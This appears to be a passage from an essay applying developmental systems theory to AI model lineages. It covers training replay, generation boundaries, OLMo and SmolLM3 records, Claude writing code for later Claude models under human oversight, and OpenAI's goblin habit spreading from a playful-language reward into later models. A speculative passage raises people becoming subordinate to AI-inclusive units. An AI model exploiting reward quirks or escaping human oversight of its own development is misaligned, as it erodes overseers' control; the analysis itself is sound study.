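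Even the same weights and prompt don't always give the same output. Companies process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different total. The small programs that do this arithmetic on the chip are called kernels, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) confirms that with the kernels usually used to serve large models, one request's output can depend on the others in its batch. Engineers can prevent this, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one group got identical outputs from the open model Qwen3-8B in 1,000 repeated runs, with a throughput loss of about 61.5%, which another team later cut to about 34%.

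Weights encode a model's behaviour, given everything needed to run them. But this applies to using a finished model, and explains little about how developers make the next one.

### Recipes, data and their sizes

A training recipe encodes at most a kind of model, because the weights also depend on the seed. By Maynard Smith's standard, it probably does encode a kind of model. Developers try changes to the recipe on small models and keep the ones that raise scores, so the recipe carries information about the abilities that led them to keep each change. That information would be something like "make a model that writes working code" rather than the value of any particular weight.

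The recipe may also pass Shea's test. Training software produces different models from different recipes. Developers store recipes in systems that track every change and detect corrupted files. This resembles DNA proofreading, but only loosely, because programmers built those systems to preserve software in general, not the traits of AI models.

The third claim, that data encode the model, is true of much of the knowledge stored in a model but false of its design. The same text can train a network with one billion weights or one with seventy billion. Also, only part of the corpus carries information under Maynard Smith's definition. Worked answers that staff wrote and kept because they improved the model are selected signals. A nineteenth-century novel carries information only in Shannon's sense, since its author did not write it for a neural network. If a developer tests several filters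 and keeps the one that lets such novels through, only the choice of novels becomes a signal.

Comparing the sizes of a model's weights, training data and code helps to show which could contain the others. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 7B in November 2025, along with its data and training code. The figures below round the model's size to 7 billion weights and leave out the later, smaller stages of training.

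| Item | Approximate size | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 8 bytes | One 64-bit number |
| Training code and settings | 10 megabytes | A generous allowance, without general software libraries |
| Weights | 14 gigabytes | 7 billion weights at two bytes each |
| Pretraining text | 24 terabytes | 5.9 trillion tokens at about four bytes each |

The weights take up about 1,400 times as much space as the training code, which is far too short to specify them without the training text. Mitchell and Cheney similarly point out that a genome is too small to specify the position of every cell. The human genome comes to roughly 0.8 gigabytes at Maynard Smith's two bits per base.

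The training text is about 1,700 times larger than the weights, which have room for only about a fiftieth of a bit per token, so training has to discard nearly all the detail. This fits Mitchell and Cheney's scheme, in which training corresponds to evolution, the weights to the genome, and running the model to development. It is harder to reconcile with comparing training to the growth of an embryo. The scheme works well for a single model, but in a lineage where each model is trained from scratch, training has to count as development because it happens again in each generation.

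### Replaying a training run

The best objection to treating training as development is that a training run, unlike an embryo's development, can be replayed. If the same code, data, seed and hardware always produce the same weights, anyone with those inputs already has the weights in coded form. Oyama's claim that information arises during development would then look wrong for AI.

In practice, a replay has to control rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 each time, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Programs often keep running totals in a finer format, which makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

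A chip does many additions at once, and ordinary kernels may combine the results in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, identifies this as the typical reason that training runs fail to repeat. *DASH* (2026) measured the effect on gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the weights. Over ten identical passes, ordinary kernels gave gradients that differed by around 0.0001 in absolute terms, while deterministic kernels gave gradients that were identical to the bit. Such differences can grow as training continues. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, two runs of the same configuration that differ only in effects this small produce meaningfully different models.

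A developer who wants an exact replay therefore has to fix:

- the starting weights and every seed;
- the tokenized data, their order, and which examples share a batch;
- the versions of the training code, compiler and libraries;
- the number formats and the order of additions in each kernel;
- the type and number of chips and how they divide the work, unless the kernels give the same result for any division;
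- every restart, skipped batch and change of settings during the run.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model's own answers become training data. Usually one program generates the answers and another trains the model, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the two can compute quite different probabilities for the same answer. The paper's method makes both programs add numbers in the same tree-shaped order, regardless of how many chips share the work. If people grade the answers or the model searches the live web, the developer also has to record the grades and search results.

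Engineers are solving the arithmetic part. DeepSeek reports that its kernels are deterministic throughout its whole training process, with little loss of speed. *CertiSum* (2026) is aimed at making training produce bit-identical results across different platforms and ways of dividing the work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact reproducibility of large models "a *tractable engineering problem*". This is probably right, although much of the paper's evidence comes from running models rather than training them. A company's claim about its own software is also weaker evidence than an outsider's replay of a full training run.

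Suppose someone can replay Olmo 3 7B exactly. A person who already had the 24 terabytes of text could receive the model as about 10 megabytes of code and settings, plus a log of the run, instead of 14 gigabytes of weights. Rebuilding it would take about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. That is about 20 years on one chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, or about a week on a thousand such chips. The recipe looks like the message to this person, but the text would look like the message to someone who had the code and lacked the text. Even with exact replay, the source and channel can swap depending on what the recipient already has.

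A replayable training run weakens developmental systems theory in another way. A developer could put the code, text, seed and log in one archive, which, together with a description of the machine, would be a program for producing the model's weights. This program would determine the weights before the run began, even if nobody could find out what they were without running it. No such program could be written for an embryo, because its development depends on molecular noise that nobody can repeat. Oyama's claim that information comes into being during development is therefore less convincing for a replayable run than for an embryo. The theory's claim that no single resource holds the plan survives, because producing the weights requires every part of the archive and a machine that does the arithmetic in the same way.

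Replaying a run only produces the same model again, at a much higher cost than copying the weights. To make a successor, developers change the recipe or the data, and they can't learn from replay alone which of the things they kept will make the new model resemble the old one. Replay can give them a noise-free baseline for experiments. But changing one ingredient may also alter the course of training by chance, much as a new seed would, so comparing a single pair of runs can be misleading.

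## The life cycle as the unit, and where one model generation ends

Few people would call a model a new generation if it came from an exact replay of an earlier training run. A successor trained on different data looks more like one. Deciding such cases requires an account of what a generation is, and Griffiths and Gray base theirs on a process. They define a developmental process as a series of events that initiates new cycles of itself. A lineage is then a chain of life cycles, each started by one or more earlier cycles. Small changes arise when one cycle starts another, and some variants start more new cycles than others. For Griffiths and Gray, evolution is this differential reproduction of variant life cycles, and the copying of genes is only one part of each cycle.

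Griffiths and Stotz find an early version of the idea in Waddington, who in 1952 described living things as processes nested inside slower ones. Physiology takes seconds to hours, development takes a fair part of a life, and evolution takes many lives. AI has similar layers. A model answers a question in seconds, trains for weeks or months, and belongs to a line of models that may continue for years. An animal's development clearly starts at the fertilised egg, but it is much less clear where a model's development begins and ends.

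### Elvis Presley, the thumb and the scar

If everything that affects development belongs to the developmental system, the system has no boundary. Kim Sterelny illustrated this objection with the example of Elvis Presley, who influenced many people's development, at least in their taste in music. It would be odd to count him as part of what human beings inherit.

Griffiths and Gray reply that the system includes only what helps to produce features that have an evolutionary explanation. A man's ancestry explains why he has a thumb, while an accident with a knife explains the scar on it. The system therefore includes whatever reliably helps to build thumbs, but not the knife. Hearing some music in childhood might be included, if people need it to develop a normal musical sense, but Elvis is not, because no particular singer is necessary.

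The same reasoning includes the web as a whole in a model's developmental system but excludes single web pages. Suppose a model ends its answers with a proverb because a batch of odd customer-service transcripts slipped past the filters. That habit is like a scar, an accident of one model's development, while the ability to reply in the user's own language is like a thumb, because every model in the line has it.

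But an AI model can pass on the equivalent of a scar. If the company trains the next model on answers that end in proverbs, that model may pick up the habit, and after a few rounds the habit will be as typical of the line as any other trait. Under Griffiths and Gray's rule, the old models' answers then count as part of the developmental system, because they rebuild the habit in each generation. The transcripts still don't count, because they acted only once. In practice, nobody can tell whether a new trait is a lasting feature of the line or a one-off until several generations have passed, and many model lines have had only a handful.

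### Sunlight and the archive

Sunlight passes the thumb test because plants can't develop without it. But on Griffiths and Gray's account, a line of plants inherits its relationship to sunlight, not the sunlight itself. Relationships were awkward for the extended replicator. A life cycle can include them because it is made of events, and forming a relationship is an event.

Griffiths and Stotz mention male scrub jays, which take over territories from their fathers, on land that existed before either bird. Griffiths and Gray likewise saw a basic similarity between building a nest, maintaining an old one and moving into a hole in a tree. In all three cases, natural selection may explain why the animal has a nest at that point in its life.

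Developers get training text in much the same three ways. They pay people to write it, clean up last year's collection, or download an archive that somebody else maintains. The download is part of the life cycle even though the archive would exist without it. If a newspaper blocks a developer's crawler, the newspaper's archive doesn't change, but the life cycle loses the download, and later model generations can inherit that loss until someone negotiates a licence.

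### Parts that renew at different rates

The resources used to develop a model are replaced at different times. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and trains a new network from random weights once a year. The periods in the table are illustrative guesses for such a company.

| Resource | Period of renewal | Releases per renewal | What renewal involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | 4 to 12 months | 1 to 3 | Fresh text, new filters and new proportions |
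| Weights from a random start | 1 year | 3 | A new pretraining run |
| Tokenizer | 2 to 3 years | 6 to 9 | A new vocabulary, usually with a new network |
| Hardware | 2 to 5 years | 6 to 15 | New chips arrive in batches and run beside the old ones |
| Codebase | Daily in parts, perhaps never as a whole | No clear number | Thousands of small edits |
| Staff | Monthly in parts, mostly within 4 years | About 12 | New people learn from those who stay |

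The company never renews all the resources at once, so a complete turnover of resources can't mark the end of a model generation. The same is true of animals, since a badger sett may outlast many generations of badgers, while a mother makes new milk for each litter.

Griffiths and Stotz instead place the boundary between one life cycle and the next at the point where the mechanisms that let the cycle reproduce itself have to be reconstructed from relatively simple resources. A badger born in an old sett still begins a new life cycle, because it develops from a single cell. For an AI model, the obvious equivalent is the point when the network consists of random numbers and hasn't learned anything yet. By this marker, a new pretraining run starts a generation, but a delivery of chips does not.

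Read strictly, however, the marker fits poorly. The mechanisms that let a model line continue are mostly outside the network, in the data pipeline, the code and the engineers' knowledge, and the company never returns these to a simple starting point. A new generation would therefore begin only when somebody founds a new company. A looser reading, in which only the model's own typical features have to be rebuilt, is more useful for explaining why one model resembles another. But it loses part of what Griffiths and Stotz meant, since an animal also rebuilds its own means of reproduction.

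### Training runs, releases and fine-tuned branches

A training run from scratch has a clear beginning, but the saved file it produces is a less satisfactory end point because it hasn't yet started a new cycle. Developers also delete the results of many small test runs, but this doesn't rule out a life cycle, since oaks have one even though most acorns never become oaks. A deleted test model can even influence its successors if the team changed a setting because of its scores.

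The period from one release to the next includes the rest of the loop. Customers use the model, pay for it and complain about it, and their ratings and conversations may become training data, so each release helps to start the next. But companies choose release dates partly for commercial reasons, and a release may be a new network, the old network with more post-training, or the old network with new standing instructions.

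A fine-tuned branch starts from a copy of trained weights, and other people can start further branches from it, so it clearly begins new cycles of its own kind. But it lacks reconstruction, because nearly all its abilities are present from the start. It resembles a strawberry runner that has taken root. There are botanical reasons to call the runner a new individual, and also to call it an outlying part of the old plant.

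For models trained from scratch, the best candidate combines the first two. The cycle runs from the start of one pretraining run to the start of the next run that draws on it, and includes the post-training, releases and use in between. For a family of fine-tuned copies, branching is the only repeating event, so the branch has to serve as the cycle.

How we count generations affects how strong the evidence for inheritance looks. Suppose a company pretrains network A, releases it as A1, trains the same weights further to make A2 and A3, and then pretrains network B from scratch, partly on answers that A3 wrote. This lineage has four generations if we count releases, but two if we count fresh starts. If all four models tend to use bullet points, someone counting releases could say that the trait was inherited three times. But A2 and A3 began with A1's weights, so the trait only had to persist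 through further training in those two steps, whereas B had to learn it from scratch.

### Who starts each round

Griffiths and Gray's life cycles start new cycles of themselves, whereas a model normally sits on a server until people decide to build another one. The cycle might therefore belong to the company, and models might be like birds' nests. Birds build similar nests every spring, but biologists ordinarily study the life cycle of the bird.

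A lineage can depend on outside help to reproduce. Farmers start every new seedless banana plant from a piece of an old one, and viruses need a host cell for every round of copying. The definition requires only that earlier cycles cause later ones. Copying an older model's weights into a newer one clearly meets this requirement, but if the newer model is trained from scratch, the older one is a cause only if its answers or failures shaped the newer one. If the developers would have built the same model anyway, the two are more like separate products of one developer than parent and offspring.

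So both cycles can exist at once, with the model's nested inside the company's, but either can continue without the other. A company that scraps its own models and licenses a rival's continues its business cycle while its model line ends. If a company publishes its weights and then goes bankrupt, other people can continue its model line.

### One lineage or two

When two processes are this tightly bound together, Griffiths and Gray ask whether the parts could separate again and continue as lineages of their own. Mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but have lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own, so they and their cells now form one lineage. A cuckoo can't breed without a host, but the host species would do well without cuckoos, so they are two lineages.

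In a training pipeline, a grader model is clearly separable from the model it grades, since developers can use the grader on something else the next day. A tokenizer is also separable from the weights trained with it, because anyone can build a new network around it, but those weights need retraining before they can work with another tokenizer. A teacher and a distilled student are closely connected during training and entirely separable afterwards.

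Read literally, the word "could" makes the test find separate lineages nearly everywhere, because engineers can detach almost any part of an AI system if they spend enough. The test is more informative if it asks what can separate at ordinary cost and still be continued. By this test, a published model and the company that made it are two lineages. An unpublished model is closer to the mitochondrion because its line can't continue outside the company, although the company could continue without it.

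### Whole trained models as the population

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, instead defines the organism as a whole trained model with frozen weights, and the population as the set of such models and their lineages. Training counts as development, as it does in developmental systems theory. Reproduction includes copying a checkpoint, fine-tuning, distillation, and retraining with changes to the architecture, data or objective. The population is Darwinian if descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, lineages vary because of inherited changes, and lineages that do better in deployment are more likely to serve as parents.

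The inherited trait is what Dalla Riva calls an encoding, meaning which states of the world a model's predictions keep apart and which they merge. Merging costs something whenever the training text distinguishes the merged states. Suppose half of all texts are in one language and half in another, and in a certain context the next token is always "a" in the first and always "b" in the second. A model that keeps the languages apart is never surprised there. One that merges them can do no better than give each token a probability of 0.5, which costs about 0.69 per token on the usual loss. If such contexts make up a tenth of the text, the excess loss, Δ, is about 0.07. In the simplest version of the theory, the fitness of an encoding p is

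F(p) = C − Δ(p)

where C is a constant, and the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness. With C set to 1, the two models have fitnesses of 1 and about 0.93. If they are the only candidates, the model that merges the languages is still chosen as parent about 48% of the time. Selection would remove it only slowly.

Dalla Riva tested this on populations of very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages. The experiment used the Wright–Fisher model, a standard scheme in population genetics in which each generation draws its parents at random, weighted by fitness. Selection lowered the average loss weakly but persistently, and the random scatter around the prediction was about as large as the theory implies. This is good evidence that the mathematics describes such a population,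 but the experiment built in the rule for choosing parents, so it can't show whether companies choose parents that way.

Dalla Riva acknowledges that the theory holds only if a model's fitness doesn't depend much on which other models exist, and if the uses of models stay roughly constant for a while. In a commercial market, though, a cheap coding model loses much of its appeal once three rivals offer one. The paper presents the result as a framework for hypotheses and controlled experiments, more plausible for small laboratory populations than for companies' products.

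The list of ways to reproduce also has a problem. A fine-tuned copy gets its encoding from its parent, but a network trained from scratch has to work out its own from the text. By Dalla Riva's own theorem, the simplest encoding with no excess loss depends only on which distinctions the training text supports, so two unconnected companies that trained ideal models on the same text would arrive at the same encoding. Parent and offspring can therefore share an encoding simply because they share a corpus. The definition works well for copied weights, but for retraining it can count a resemblance as heredity without showing that the earlier model contributed to it. The life-cycle definition at least requires a causal link between the two rounds.

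Another part of Dalla Riva's paper supports the life-cycle view by separating the text that trains a model from the benchmarks, customers and deployments that decide which lineages survive. Whether a proof is valid may barely affect the next token, so training may teach validity weakly, even though evaluators care about it a great deal. The reverse may be true of fine spelling patterns. If so, a life cycle that ends with training leaves out part of what shapes the lineage, which is a good reason to include testing and use. Dalla Riva also notes that models change the world they are supposed to track, because their text enters later corpora and their code becomes infrastructure.

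### AI as part of some other life cycle

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey doubts that today's models reproduce. He writes that systems that are repeatedly retrained and updated show "persistence without descent". Improvements accumulate, much as Lamarck thought acquired characteristics did, but they do so within a single enduring system that produces no offspring.

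This description fits a service well if its owner keeps adjusting the same weights. It fits less well when a company discards the old weights and starts again from random numbers, and it hardly fits published models, which thousands of people can copy and alter while the original stays unchanged. Rainey would probably answer that the models don't reproduce independently because people do the copying, but the banana plants don't reproduce independently either, and they have lineages.

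Rainey's main subject is transitions in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. The standard examples are mergers, like the one that produced mitochondria. Rainey asks whether a lineage could instead produce the new part itself and then absorb it into its own reproduction, a process he calls an autogenic transition. Lineages can give rise to new lineages from their own tissue. Some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have spread beyond the animals they began in, and they evolve as they pass from one animal to another.

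Rainey describes three routes by which people and AI might form such a whole, and he calls the analysis speculative. On one route, AI systems never reproduce but change the conditions under which people do. On another, AI systems become replicating lineages and enter partnerships with people, as symbionts do. The third route has most in common with developmental systems theory. AI becomes part of the human developmental system because some stable rule ensures that children receive AI systems derived from those their parents used. The AI doesn't need to enter the human germline. Rainey notes that parents already hand down devices, subscriptions and settings, although so far this is ordinary cultural transmission.

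Griffiths and Gray set a lower standard than Rainey does. For them, AI would belong to the human developmental system as soon as people reliably needed it to develop some typical feature. Books already meet that standard in societies where nearly everyone learns to read. Rainey requires the person and the AI to vary, reproduce and pass on traits as a pair, and he counts language among the many human products that have shaped our evolution without creating a new kind of individual. It isn't certain that AI meets even the lower standard yet, because chatbots have been in wide use for less than four years, which is too short for anything to recur across human generations.

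Companies might reach this point sooner. Rainey observes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new people and produce a similar firm. This would be the first case to fit the strict reading of Griffiths and Stotz's marker, because each new firm would rebuild everything it needs to continue from a fairly compact start. The unit that reproduced would be the firm together with its AI, and the separation test would show whether the two had become one lineage. Rainey warns that the lineage that starts a transition need not end up in charge, and that people might become subordinate parts of a larger unit, as mitochondria did.

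### Later stage or new individual

In their process view, Griffiths and Stotz identify an individual by the continuity of its organisation, since an animal replaces much of its matter as it lives. One continuous process, from its reconstruction to its end, is one individual, however much it changes. A caterpillar is the same insect as the butterfly it becomes, but that butterfly's offspring are new individuals.

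By this standard, A1, A2 and A3 in the earlier example are stages of one individual, provided that each replaces the last. Network B is a new individual in the same lineage. It may have the same brand name and a similar manner, but its organisation was rebuilt from random weights rather than continued from A3's. A company's claim that its model has improved since last year is literally true of A3 but only loosely true of B, which is a different individual from last year's model.

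Copying makes individuals harder to identify. If the company keeps A1 in service and fine-tunes a copy for hospitals, both models continue A1's organisation, but they can't both be the same individual as A1 without being the same as each other. The easiest solution is to say that the unchanged model is A1 and the hospital model is a new individual that budded from it. If the company alters both copies, that solution fails, and it seems better to say that one individual became two, as when an amoeba divides. A distilled student is a simpler case, since it has its own training history and is therefore a new individual. It can have several teachers as ancestors because a life cycle can arise from several earlier ones.

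Rainey's phrase is therefore right about A1 to A3 but wrong about B, unless the individual is the company. A company persists through all these changes, replacing one model with another as a bird replaces its feathers in a moult. Dalla Riva's definition makes the opposite mistake because it treats every modified descendant as an offspring, so A2 would be the child of A1 even if A1 no longer existed separately. The distinction matters for explaining resemblance. A3 can be like A1 simply because nothing changed the relevant weights, but any likeness between B and A3 has to come from something the developers carried across or from both networks having learned the same thing about the world.

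## Developers' records of what one model passes to the next

Developers' documents are the first place to look for what they carried from an old model to a new one. Companies publish technical reports on how they built a model and system cards on how they tested it. A few also publish training logs, which list measurements taken at intervals during training, such as the loss and training speed. Nobody compiled these documents to test developmental systems theory, so calling a recurring item in them "inherited" is an extrapolation.

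### The OLMo series

Most companies publish too little for an outsider to list what changed between two models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes far more about its OLMo series. With the first model, described in *OLMo* (2024), it released the weights, training data, training and testing code, copies of the model saved during training, and logs. It released the same kinds of material with the next two generations, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and the Olmo Team's *Olmo 3* (2025).

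| Resource | What continued | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Ai2 published it each time | At least 2 trillion tokens for the first OLMo and up to 6 trillion for OLMo 2, which also had new late-stage data; a recipe called Dolma 3 for Olmo 3 |
| Tokenizer | The main models all read tokens | Bolmo, a side branch, reads bytes |
| Architecture | Every generation had a version with 7 billion weights | Changes for stability in OLMo 2, a longer text window in Olmo 3, a new design in Olmo Hybrid |
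| Training code | Ai2 published it each time | More stable infrastructure for OLMo 2; a redesigned Olmo-core in October 2026 |
| Post-training | OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both had Instruct models | New methods in OLMo 2; Think and RL Zero models in Olmo 3 |
| Tests | Ai2 published the evaluation code each time | Olmo 3's tools include one for keeping test questions out of the training data |

Some of these changes are large. Olmo 3 can take in 65,000 tokens at once, 16 times as many as OLMo 2, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* dates Olmo Hybrid to March 2026 and credits its architecture with doubling data efficiency.

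Ai2 also changed the infrastructure, architecture, late-stage data and post-training together between the first OLMo and OLMo 2. A reader can't tell from the reports which of these changes caused any difference in how the two models write, or which of the things that stayed the same explains any resemblance.

A shared name is even weaker evidence of continuity. Ai2 describes Olmo-core 3, announced in October 2026, as a redesigned training stack for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token. That description suggests a break with the earlier code, despite the name. Finding out how much of that code survived requires comparing the files, which Ai2 has made public.

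Ai2 released four 7-billion-weight variants of the first OLMo, which differed in architecture, in the rule for adjusting the weights and in the chips used to train them. If the four variants behaved much alike, then by the vitamin C rule an OLMo model's developmental system includes suitable chips but no particular type.

Bolmo is a similar case involving the tokenizer. Ai2 made it by retrofitting existing language models to work on bytes, the raw units in which computers store text. So a model line may be able to replace even a tokenizer it has used for years without discarding the trained weights.

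The release history can also make continued training look like inheritance. Data Phoenix reports that Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by continuing Olmo 3's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The model gained more than 20 points on a test of following instructions. Because it came from further training of the same model, Olmo 3.1 Think is a later stage of the same individual as Olmo 3 Think, and any traits they share only had to persist through those three weeks.

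The Olmo Team calls its package a "model flow" and says it includes every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency used to build the models. This is probably as close as any developer has come to documenting a developmental system, but the package contains only files. Someone who downloads everything still needs chips and people who know what to do when the loss suddenly jumps. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* names 18 people who developed the base models, which shows who had this knowledge but not what they knew.

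### A fault in SmolLM3

Lewis Tunstall writes in a lecture abstract, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that matter in training a model never reach the final paper. He co-wrote Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an attempt to record some of those decisions. The playbook describes how Hugging Face, which hosts open models and trains some of its own, trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens.

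The playbook advises teams to start from a proven model's design and settings, which means "inheriting all that accumulated knowledge". This kind of inheritance also happens between companies. The first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's.

From then on, the rule is to make a change only after testing that it helps, and each change that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next test. A team therefore needs evidence to change a setting but not to keep it, and according to the playbook, nobody has the time or computing power to test everything. A setting may recur because the model performs worse without it or only because nobody has tried changing it, and a record that it was kept for five generations doesn't show which.

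The team had trained SmolLM3 on 1 trillion tokens when it found that half the network's weights had started from bad values. The software had set the seeds incorrectly for tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within each layer among several chips. The loss curve looked fine, but the model's test scores were lower than expected. The team compared them with scores from copies of SmolLM2 saved partway through its training, and found that SmolLM3 was performing about as well as the smaller model and levelling off at similar points. If the run had continued, it would have cost almost twice as much as SmolLM2's and produced a model no better. The team fixed the fault and started again.

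Here, an old model influenced its successor only through people who had seen how it behaved, and the result was a restart. The team is well placed to know why it stopped its own run, although the low scores might have revealed the fault even without SmolLM2.

The episode is also a warning about training logs. An outsider who had only the loss curve would have seen a healthy run.

After this experience, Hugging Face advised developers to start testing early in the run and to ask the makers of comparable models for copies saved during training. The team had already been testing partway through, which is how it caught the fault, but the expense of the fault gave it more reason to insist on the practice. Advice is weaker evidence than what a team does. According to the playbook, the team was under a tight deadline and rushed into training before many of its post-training tests were ready. One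 of them, a test of long documents called RULER, arrived only a few days before the release.

Some of SmolLM3's data provide better evidence of a resource passing from one model to the next. While training SmolLM2, the team saw that the model's scores in mathematics and code were too low, so it built two new datasets, FineMath and Stack-Edu, and added them partway through the run. The team made these fixes part of its plan for SmolLM3 from the start, with FineMath in the first stage of training and Stack-Edu and a higher-quality part of FineMath in the second.

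A history of their use can't show whether SmolLM3 would have been worse at mathematics and code without them. The second stage also included question-and-answer data labelled "Qwen", so some of what SmolLM3 learned apparently came from Alibaba's models.

### Models that help to build their successors

AI used to have no good counterpart to the brush turkey, which builds the mound that incubates its eggs. Anthropic's Claude models are getting closer to being one, because Claude now does much of the work on later versions of itself.

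| Measure | Figure | Period | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code contributions that Claude wrote | Over 90% | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged daily by the typical engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times | April to June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Average daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times | July to September 2026 | Anthropic |
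| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 | Anthropic, with Claude as the rater |
| Rate of improvement in Anthropic's models, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | Since October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's index |

The figures for May and the spring come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which puts Claude's share of the code in the low single digits before February 2025. The later code figures come from the company's filings for a stock market listing, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

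The two sets of figures may not be comparable. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the prospectus doesn't define a "contribution" or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. According to the prospectus, nobody outside the company has verified several of its operating metrics. The figure rises from 8 to 45 times in a single quarter, but one number is for the typical engineer and the other is an average, which a few people running many copies of Claude could push up. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to publish large numbers, because it sells Claude as a programmer.

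More code doesn't mean proportionately more research. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

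The 26% figure comes from a different kind of measurement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, from 0 for no AI to 5 for full autonomy. A rating of 4 means that Claude does most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise. Less than 1% of the work was at that level in February, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously in August. Having Claude rate work done by models of its own family is an obvious weakness, although it isn't clear which way this would bias the result.

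METR supplied the best outside evidence in November 2026, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR also found that human researchers were still in control and used the models mainly as assistants. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

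Staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but this estimate deserves much less weight. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

Diario Popular reports that Anthropic could remove confidential material from METR's report and took out most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR therefore asked the public to rely on its judgement more than usual. Anthropic's reason, that the details might help competitors, is plausible. It is also a reason to expect closed companies to generally withhold the training information that matters most for explaining what their models inherit.

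The investigation also revealed that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A historian who reconstructed the Claude lineage from its releases would miss these models, although they may have written much of the code for the next model.

A model can write its successor's code without passing on any of its own traits. If Claude writes a program that loads training data faster, the next Claude will be cheaper to train but no more like its predecessor. Training data and automated tests are more likely to make successive models alike. Business Standard reports that Claude increasingly works on both, but the 90% figure covers only code. People also still direct the process. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not expect to be able to let Claude design and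 build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. The evidence so far shows that Claude is an important contributor to the developmental system of the next Claude, but not that it reproduces itself.

### The goblins in OpenAI's models

A well-documented trait that passed from one OpenAI model to the next is a habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors. It began with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it as far as GPT-5.5. After GPT-5.1's launch, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated.

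ChatGPT then offered users a choice of personalities, one of them called "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other. OpenAI's account of what happened has five steps:

1. The company trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.
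2. Reinforcement learning therefore made the words more common when the model had the Nerdy instructions.
3. They also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.
4. Answers that the models produced in training were reused as fine-tuning data. OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in the data for GPT-5.5.
5. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

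Step 1 has the best support, because OpenAI compared answers to the same problems. Step 3 has weaker support. If the habit spread from Nerdy answers to the rest, that would explain why the two rates rose together, but another reward that favoured whimsical writing could also have raised both. OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests transfer.

The last two steps matter most for inheritance, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish how GPT-5.5 acquired the habit. GPT-5.5 could have learned it from the older models' answers, or from the reward, because its training began before OpenAI had found the cause. If OpenAI built GPT-5.5 from an earlier model's weights, the habit could also have come with them. The figures from public use also depend on what people ask, and users who had heard about the goblins may have brought them up. Users' prompts can't be the whole explanation, though, because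 employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Even so, this is a real counterpart to the invented case of the proverbs. The habit also stopped depending on the condition that had produced it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4, but they rose again in GPT-5.5. A developmental systems theorist could count both the reward and the reused answers as inherited resources. A defender of replicators could reply that the reused text, including its mentions of goblins, is copied and is therefore a fairly ordinary replicator.

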